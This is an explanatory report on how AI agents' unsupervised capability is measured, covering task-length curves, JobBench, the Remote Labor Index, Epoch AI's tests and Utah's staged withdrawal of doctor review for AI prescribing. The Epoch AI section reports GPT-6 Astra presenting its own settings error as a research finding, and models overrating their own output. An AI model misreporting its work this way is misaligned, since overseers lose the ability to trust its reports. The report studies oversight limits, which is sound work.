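The slope of the success curve is then −γ ÷ σ, where γ (gamma) is how quickly critical steps accumulate as tasks get longer, and σ (sigma) is how unpredictable the model's errors are. γ should be high for software, because one wrong line can stop a program from working, and low for presentations, which may still be acceptable with one weak slide.

This is plausible, but a high σ could also produce a flat curve, and the slope alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Differences in subject matter evidently don't fully explain the flat curve either. Computer and mathematical tasks are the closest to METR's, yet their slope in the MIT study was only −0.25, flatter than the average.

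Differences in how the researchers measured time probably also contribute to the gap. METR timed people doing most of its tasks, while the MIT raters estimated how long a task would take, usually after reading the AI answers. Random errors in those estimates would mix short tasks with long ones and flatten the curve. But these errors alone could turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.31 only if the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about four. That is a large error even for guesses about unfamiliar examples, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

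The 700-word limit is another likely cause. A week's work on a training programme would normally produce far more than two pages, so a rater who accepted a two-page outline as minimally sufficient may have been judging much less than a week's work. An agent that had to produce the full programme, with a budget and materials for each session, would have many more chances to make mistakes.

The steepness of the curve also determines how much the success rate must rise for the time horizon to grow. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's estimate. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' 50% horizon rose from three or four hours to a week, but their success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose only from about 50% to 65%. On a curve this flat, the 50% horizon grows tenfold when the success rate on tasks near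 the old horizon rises from 50% to 58%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the same growth requires a rise from 50% to 87%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate, which people also need to know when deciding whether to check the work.

If progress continued at the same pace, success rates on most of the tasks in the study would reach 80% to 95% by 2029, judged by the minimally sufficient standard. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly than before. Other measures of AI progress in 2026 make a slowdown look less likely than it did when they wrote the paper. But an agent with a 90% success rate on each task would still have only a 12% chance of getting 20 dependent tasks right in a row.

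Task length is a useful first guide to what an agent can do alone in software work that automatic tests can score, especially above half an hour, but it is a weak guide for written work. In the MIT study, the best models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, so a manager could hardly have achieved an 80% success rate by choosing shorter tasks.

### Counting steps instead of hours

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's complexity by its number of steps. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, object to using human working time because it depends partly on who does the work, so a slow typist would make the same task look harder. They used recordings of agents attempting tasks from 43 benchmarks.

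A computer program groups each agent's clicks and keystrokes into steps with a purpose, such as adjusting the title fonts in a presentation. It then groups small steps into larger ones, such as editing the presentation's layout and theme. The complexity of a piece of work, k, is the number of the smallest steps it contains. SR(k) is the share of pieces with complexity k that the agent completed, and H is the success rate that the user requires. The agent's autonomy is then:

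Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

It is the highest complexity at which the agent still meets the required success rate. Invented results for an invoice agent show how this works.

| Complexity (k) | Work | Attempts | Successes | SR(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the order | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| 2 | Also compare the price | 300 | 273 | 91% |
| 3 | Also enter the invoice | 300 | 261 | 87% |
| 4 | Also choose the budget | 100 | 74 | 74% |
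| 5 | Also schedule the payment | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 6 | Also notify the supplier | 12 | 7 | 58% |

If the company requires 95% success, the agent's autonomy is 1, and at 90% it is 2. At 80% the formula gives 5, because the agent succeeded in 13 of 16 attempts (81%) at level 5, even though it fell below 80% at level 4. But with so few attempts, the true rate at level 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. Wang and colleagues also ask for statistical confidence in their written definition, but the formula leaves it out. A careful company would choose 3, the last level before success first drops below 80%.

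An advantage of this measure is that users must choose H, so they can't quote an agent's autonomy without saying how much failure is acceptable. Unlike Feng and colleagues' levels, it measures what an agent can do, so an agent could score 6 and still stop to ask permission at every step.

Steps are also an imperfect measure of complexity because they record what an agent did, so an agent that took a roundabout route could make a simple task look complex. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by merging repeated actions into one step. To check the result, they had a language model compare descriptions of tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex 82.6% of the time. That is enough to support broad comparisons between simple and complex work, but the difference between levels 3 and 4 may mean little for a single task.

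For most types of work outside computing, business and office tasks, the benchmarks contained hardly any tasks with more than six steps. Agents did best at software engineering, but their success there still fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Their autonomy fell less on design tasks. The recordings come from many different agents, so these results describe the field as a whole and will understate the best agents of late 2026.

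Agents were better at self-contained activities, such as analysing information they already had or producing a document, than at finding information or coordinating with other people. They had particular trouble finding information on simpler tasks. This fits the earlier contrast between a model given the order in its prompt and an agent that has to look for it. A task isn't safe to leave unchecked just because it has few steps. For example, finding the right supplier among three with similar names may take one step, but every later step depends on the answer.

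When a task is too complex for an agent to reach the required success rate, Wang and colleagues recommend breaking it into simpler parts. In their example, a user who wants a learning algorithm implemented might give the agent one component at a time. This is sensible advice for a programmer who tests each component before asking for the next. Without such tests, the risk of failure would compound across the parts, as with the 20 accounting tasks.

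### The work that benchmarks leave out

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment, but Wang and colleagues found that these occupations dominate the benchmarks. The table shows three other fields where most of the work is digital, so agents could in principle do much of it.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
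| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Only 0.3% of the 19,179 examples across all 43 benchmarks, fewer than 60, are legal tasks. Legal work also had the lowest success rate in the MIT study, so there is little evidence about a field where mistakes seem particularly likely. Tests of whole assignments are even rarer. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, contributes only nine tasks.

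Benchmark tasks also concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers. These make up 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by the importance of its skills. Hardly any of the tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do. Many benchmark tasks are simpler than real work, and 27% need only one skill.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to verify. Developers use the same benchmarks to improve their agents, so agents probably improve fastest at the work that is easiest to test. A high score is therefore most informative for a software team and much less so for an accounts department, which would learn more by running an agent on a few hundred past invoices for which it already knows the right answers.

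## Tests on complete professional assignments

Unlike matching invoices, most professional work has no single right answer. A client who has paid for a floor plan or a market report decides whether it is good enough. Three tests measure how often agents can deliver finished work of this kind without help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that professionals had already completed, most of them on freelance platforms. *JobBench* uses office tasks based on duties that workers in WORKBank wanted to hand over. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

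In November 2026 the best agent matched the professional on about two-fifths of the freelance projects, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. The results differ partly because the three scores measure different things.

| Test | Source of tasks | Grader | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers | Three people per project | Projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
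| JobBench | 130 tasks written around duties workers want to hand over | An AI model | The weighted share of each task's requirements that the agent meets | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| Epoch AI's test | Work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly | People, by hand | The share of an employee's requirements that the agent meets | About 82% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

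The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, built the index. They bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers hired through Upwork, paying $15 to $200 for each. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

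The projects include 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The researchers left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The original job was often harder than the test version because the freelancer may also have had to work out what the client wanted.

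An agent receives the brief and files for a project, works alone and hands in a result. Three people compare it with a professional's version of the same project. It passes if at least two of them think it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

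The automation rate, the share of projects that pass, is close to what a client would need to know before using an agent's work unseen. The standard is demanding, since a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. But the graders spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only in use, such as a web page that breaks when many people visit it.

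The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because nearly all the work failed and they mostly agreed by rejecting it. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own review of every piece of AI work the graders had accepted is a better reason to trust the passes.

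### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The October 2025 results come from Mazeika and colleagues, the July 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model or agent | Automation rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | October 2025 |
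| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

Better models explain only part of the rise to July. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. The July agents could spend $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. They also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. No person stepped in, so the work was still unsupervised.

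How comparable the November scores are with July's depends on who graded them. People graded the July work. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human grades on four older models. On newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. If an AI judge produced Anthropic's figures, 41.3% could be far too high, though Claude Fable 5.2 would probably still be ahead. If people graded the work, the margin of error on 240 projects is about 6 points either way, and the improvement since July is real.

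### Which projects succeed

The few successes in 2025 were mostly in sound, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing music, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports, and programmed interactive charts. These projects were also cheap. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is less than half the average price.

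Many of the failures were obvious. Graders marked 46% of the deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete, 18% as having corrupted files and 15% as inconsistent. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch.

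Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out rather than rereading text. To check a game, for example, an agent has to play it, and the July 2026 models still could not play real-time games.

The failures in July were less obvious. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. Claude Fable 5's version looked convincing at first, but the small claws holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged it unprofessional. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.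 A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to discover this, whereas anybody can spot an eight-second video. If failures keep changing this way, people will catch fewer of them by glancing at an agent's work.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took the professional longer, so choosing shorter projects wouldn't raise it. This result is closer to the flat curve for written work in the MIT study than to METR's steep one for software. Agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

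The type of project matters much more, but the index is too small to show which types agents can safely do without supervision. It has 240 projects in 23 categories, or about ten in each. Even if an agent passed all ten projects in a category, its true success rate there could be as low as about 70%. A recording studio that wanted to use an agent to separate vocals would have to run its own test.

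### JobBench: office work with conflicting sources

For JobBench, researchers led by the University of Washington chose 35 occupations whose workers rated their desire for automation above 3 out of 5 on average, favouring those with large total wages. People recruited through Prolific and Upwork drafted the tasks, and AI tools helped expand the drafts. The tasks are therefore realistic exercises, unlike those in the index, which come from work that somebody had actually produced.

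In one task, a reporter has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find the places where readings exceed the limits, and prepare material for publication. In another, a sales representative assembles a bid from a customer's request, a site survey, internal prices and a competitor's quote. The files may contradict each other, and the agent has to decide which to believe.

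Each task has an average of 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. The agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. In the water task, for example, a chain might require choosing the right limit, comparing the readings with it, and naming the towns above it. An agent that named the right towns by using the wrong limit would get nothing. The score for a task is then:

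score = total weight of the chains passed ÷ total weight of all chains

On the harder half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.9%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 42.7%. No model outside the Claude and GPT families exceeded 19%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in the arts and media (64.2%) and worst in management (38.8%). The best models of late 2026 are newer and would probably do better.

The 45.9% is an average of partial scores, so an agent could get it without completing any task in full.

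Agents seem to have more trouble finding and reconciling evidence than writing up the result. Leading models score above 70 on GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work that gives the agent a fairly tidy set of documents and asks for a finished product. They score lower on the easier half of JobBench, which needs no web searches and has fewer difficult inferences, and lower still on the harder half. Wang and colleagues' finding that agents struggle to look things up is consistent with this pattern. However, GDPval and JobBench are graded differently, so comparing them can't show how many marks agents lose for each kind of mistake.

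An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did the grading. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave almost the same scores, but two AI models can make the same mistakes. That risk is probably smaller in JobBench than in the Remote Labor Index, because JobBench's criteria refer to particular numbers and facts, and it is easier to check whether a report names the right town than whether a ring looks professional.

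The researchers also kept a task only if their trial agents had, between them, passed more than 90% of its chains at least once. This removed faulty criteria, but it must also have removed some work that no agent could do. So agents would probably score lower on the full range of duties that workers want to hand over.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could leave the task to the model. In November, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested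 met the full standard on any task.

That last result is partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work, so the result does not mean that agents can do none of the organisation's work.

The result also depends on the standard used for comparison. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of what Epoch AI expects from its own staff. A company that would have paid the contractor might reasonably accept the models' analysis.

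Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked it for a new graphic. The model's graphic contained so much information that the main point was hard to see, whereas an Epoch AI designer made a simple chart.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the other models could do. A manager who read only its report might have planned the next experiment around a mistake in the settings.

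The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company therefore can't safely replace human review by asking a model to judge its own work. A separate critic may help, as it did in the Remote Labor Index, but most projects there still failed.

Epoch AI's test covers one small research organisation with its own house style. It is most useful as an example for other employers, who could give an agent a few of their regular tasks and grade its work as they would a new colleague's.

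### Why one model's scores differ so much

Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index but 73.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. APEX-Agents covers tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take several hours and use Google's office software. Banking and legal work involves mostly text and numbers, which suit a language model, while much of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index depends on how something looks or sounds. The two scores are compatible if Claude Opus 5.5 is good at financial documents and poor at animation.

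General rankings don't show differences of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, despite the 17-point gap on Epoch AI's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but finds it bad at software engineering, so a software company would be making a mistake if it chose the model for its overall rank.

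The tests also differ in how much the agent has to find out for itself, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call "work openness" in *Work Agents*. Openness is fairly low in the Remote Labor Index, because the brief and files contain everything the professional needed, and the difficulty is mostly in the craft. JobBench's harder tasks need less craft, but the agent must search for evidence and decide which sources to trust. Epoch AI's tasks require the agent to judge what matters and to gather context, some of which is unwritten and takes an employee months to learn. A model can improve quickly at craft and still be poor at finding out what a job requires.

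An agent's score also depends on the software that runs the model. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in OpenAI's Codex, 34.6% in a second program for running agents and 33.1% in a third. A company that uses the same model with different software may therefore not get the published score. Time limits also differ between tests. JobBench gave agents an hour for each task, while the July runs of the Remote Labor Index allowed up to 24 hours.

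### Partial credit and work that nobody checks

JobBench and Epoch AI's test give partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index counts only finished work. Suppose one agent does eight of ten tasks perfectly and fails the other two completely, while another gets four-fifths of every task right. With partial credit, both average 80%. If only finished work counts, the first still scores 80%, but the second scores zero.

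A company could consider letting the first agent work unsupervised on its eight tasks once it knew which they were, but it couldn't leave the second agent unsupervised on any task. Hong and colleagues make the same point about their 65%, saying that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

Partial credit is more informative when a person will review the work. A draft that is four-fifths right may save hours if the reviewer can find and fix the rest quickly. Partial credit can also show progress before agents finish any tasks. But the percentage doesn't show how serious the missing part is, because graders choose the weights in advance and the harm depends on what happens later.

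Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells training data, includes a case where an agent left out a deadline that could be expensive to miss. A woman called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break, which can exempt up to $250,000 of her profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. A grader could fairly give the answer most of the marks, because it was right about both dates. But if her buyer pulled out and the sale slipped by a year, Anna could lose the exemption without having known about the deadline.

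## Prescribing medicine in Utah: supervision withdrawn in stages

Utah allows a few companies to test AI systems that prescribe medicine, and it plans to withdraw doctors' supervision in stages as each system treats more patients. In the first pilot, an AI from the start-up Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In a newer pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Benchmarks don't establish how much work doctors should check before they stop checking, so the state has had to decide.

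Most of the supervision is still in place. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner still authorised every Doctronic request, ten months after the state announced the pilot.

### How Utah chose the tasks

A company that wants an exemption applies to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. KUER reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

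Zach Boyd, the office's director, looks for tasks routine enough for AI to do safely. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), he gave diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples. According to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, the state liked renewals as a first test because they carry little clinical risk, take up a lot of doctors' time and help patients keep taking their medicine. Doctronic had proposed the task, partly because it suited what its AI could already do.

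The acne pilot is riskier than Doctronic's renewals in that Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment, whereas a renewal repeats a decision a doctor has already made. It is safer in that Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which controls an irregular heartbeat and can be dangerous for people with some heart conditions.

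ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other health pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually provide treatment without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

### How the AI renews a prescription

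The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewals. The state and the company signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether they have had side effects or a recent illness. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and any laboratory tests they should have had. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

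The AI can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted.

A case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, or the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a doctor, and Doctronic must tell them when a renewal came from an AI. If the AI can't match the label to the patient, however, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of referring the case to a doctor.

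Many of these safeguards work only if the patient reports a problem or the AI recognises one. But a patient may remember having a blood test without knowing that the result was bad.

Nolla's permission lasts 12 months from its launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and bars it from using the exemption for any other service.

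### The stages of review

The stages for Nolla come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), and those for Doctronic come from its agreement.

| Review by a doctor | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
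| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |

The most important change comes at the end of the first stage, when doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance and instead review them afterwards, too late to stop them from reaching the patient. This change would apply from the 101st patient for Nolla's AI and from the 251st for Doctronic's. Doctors would still review every decision until the sampling stage.

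A bill that the state drafted on 24 November 2026 makes the same distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the bill defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time. AI systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's.

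Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a case, but it sets no minimum results. Under its written terms, the AI moves to the next stage once it has served enough patients, no matter how often doctors disagreed with it. The state can, however, end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule than the signed agreement, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has at least nine classes, so this would require at least 2,250 checks. The agreement requires checks for only 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 drugs if each patient renews one. Doctors might never check a renewal for some of the less common drugs before the AI starts renewing them without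 prior approval.

Sampling in the last stage would miss most individual mistakes. Suppose Doctronic's AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are wrong. A 5% sample would include at least one of the ten about 40% of the time, and a 10% sample about 65% of the time. Patients would depend on the pharmacist to notice any mistakes outside the sample.

### What a run without serious errors would show

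Suppose doctors find no serious error in the first n cases. If each case has the same chance p of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

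p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a serious error | Point in the pilots | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's doctors stop approving in advance | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Doctronic's doctors stop approving in advance | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla moves to sampling | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic moves to sampling | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate could be far below these bounds, or even zero. But 100 cases without a serious error can't rule out a rate of 2%, because an AI with that error rate would have about a 13% chance of making no serious errors in 100 cases. One serious error in 500 cases would raise the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

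Whether 3% is low enough depends on what a serious error would do to the patient and on how often doctors make the same error. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, raised a similar question about software that detects sepsis. Tanner quotes him as saying "We don't know" whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough.

A pilot of this size can easily miss rare harms. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without the harm.

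The bound also applies only to patients like those already treated. If nearly all of the first 100 acne patients had light skin, for example, a clean record would be weak evidence of how well the AI recognises acne on dark skin. A long run of correct renewals for allergy tablets is likewise poor evidence that the AI can renew flecainide correctly. If a company replaces the underlying model halfway through, the earlier cases are evidence about a different system.

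The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only half, perhaps because they tend to accept the AI's advice, the bound after 500 cases with no serious error found doubles to 1.2%.

### Agreement with doctors and results so far

In January, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The claim appears to come from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, which it summarised in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them.

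Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, which helps explain the gap between 81% and 99.2%. A doctor who suspects a cold and one who suspects mild flu may both recommend rest and fluids. But the study is weak evidence about renewals, where the AI has to notice when a patient should stop a drug or take a different dose. If few requests were unsuitable, an AI that approved every request could agree with doctors very often while missing every patient whose prescription should change.

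The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its findings about three months into the pilot, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic assessed the risk as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

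A clinician had to authorise every request, so the absence of serious incidents shows that the AI and the clinician were safe together. The disagreements are better evidence about the AI alone, but the update doesn't report how many disagreements or patients there were. According to the update, there was also no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcome measures are scheduled for later stages.

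Nolla has registered a study comparing its AI's diagnoses and medical interviews with those of clinicians. The study plans to enrol 30 licensed clinicians and is still recruiting, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the registration. With so few clinicians, the results may depend heavily on who takes part.

### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot agreement only after it was made. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Its main argument, Tanner reports, was that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026),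 noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the pilot continued.

Doctronic counters that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it examines whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information that clinicians across the country usually have when they renew a prescription.

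This is a good reply if the AI replaces a hurried doctor who would have approved the request without reading it, but a weaker one if the AI replaces the patient's regular doctor, who may remember a worrying kidney test result or can at least look it up. Anderson considers renewals relatively low-risk but points out that an abnormal laboratory result might require a change of medication.

Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection from pharmacists, that Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Under the agreement, a worried pharmacist can refer the renewal to a doctor. This is a useful safeguard, but it moves some of the checking to pharmacists, whose workload Doctronic had promised to reduce.

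Refusing or delaying renewals can also harm patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Still, a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may be in more danger than one whose prescription an AI renews without a fresh assessment.

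The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends the pilot in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) as a way for the state to measure safety, access and costs, and to learn where the AI needs more safeguards. This is the best argument for starting with a small pilot, but it depends on the state publishing enough data for doctors to judge the results.

### Who is liable

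The agreements protect the companies from some action by the regulator but not from lawsuits by patients. The Division of Professional Licensing has agreed not to penalise Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, provided the company keeps to its agreement. It has also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The named doctor may therefore never have seen the prescription. A patient harmed by the AI can still sue Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the state.

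Nolla's agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its AI. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This matters because few customers would read the terms before requesting an acne cream from a service that starts at $4.99 a month.

The draft bill would go further, according to Nonalgorithmic. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its decision, including the developer, could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider can. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and no agreement with the state could waive this liability. Clinicians who relied on a wrong AI output would have more protection, because the law would presume they had met the standard of care unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

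## What human review adds, and how agents behave without it

Utah's plan relies on doctors noticing the AI's serious errors, just as any company that has a person approve an agent's work relies on that person to notice mistakes. Studies from 2026 suggest that reviewers catch some mistakes but miss many, especially in work that looks finished. Agents are also bad at judging whether they have succeeded, and some break rules in ways that a success rate doesn't show.

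### Analysts adopted their agent's choices

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in inferring causes from data spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

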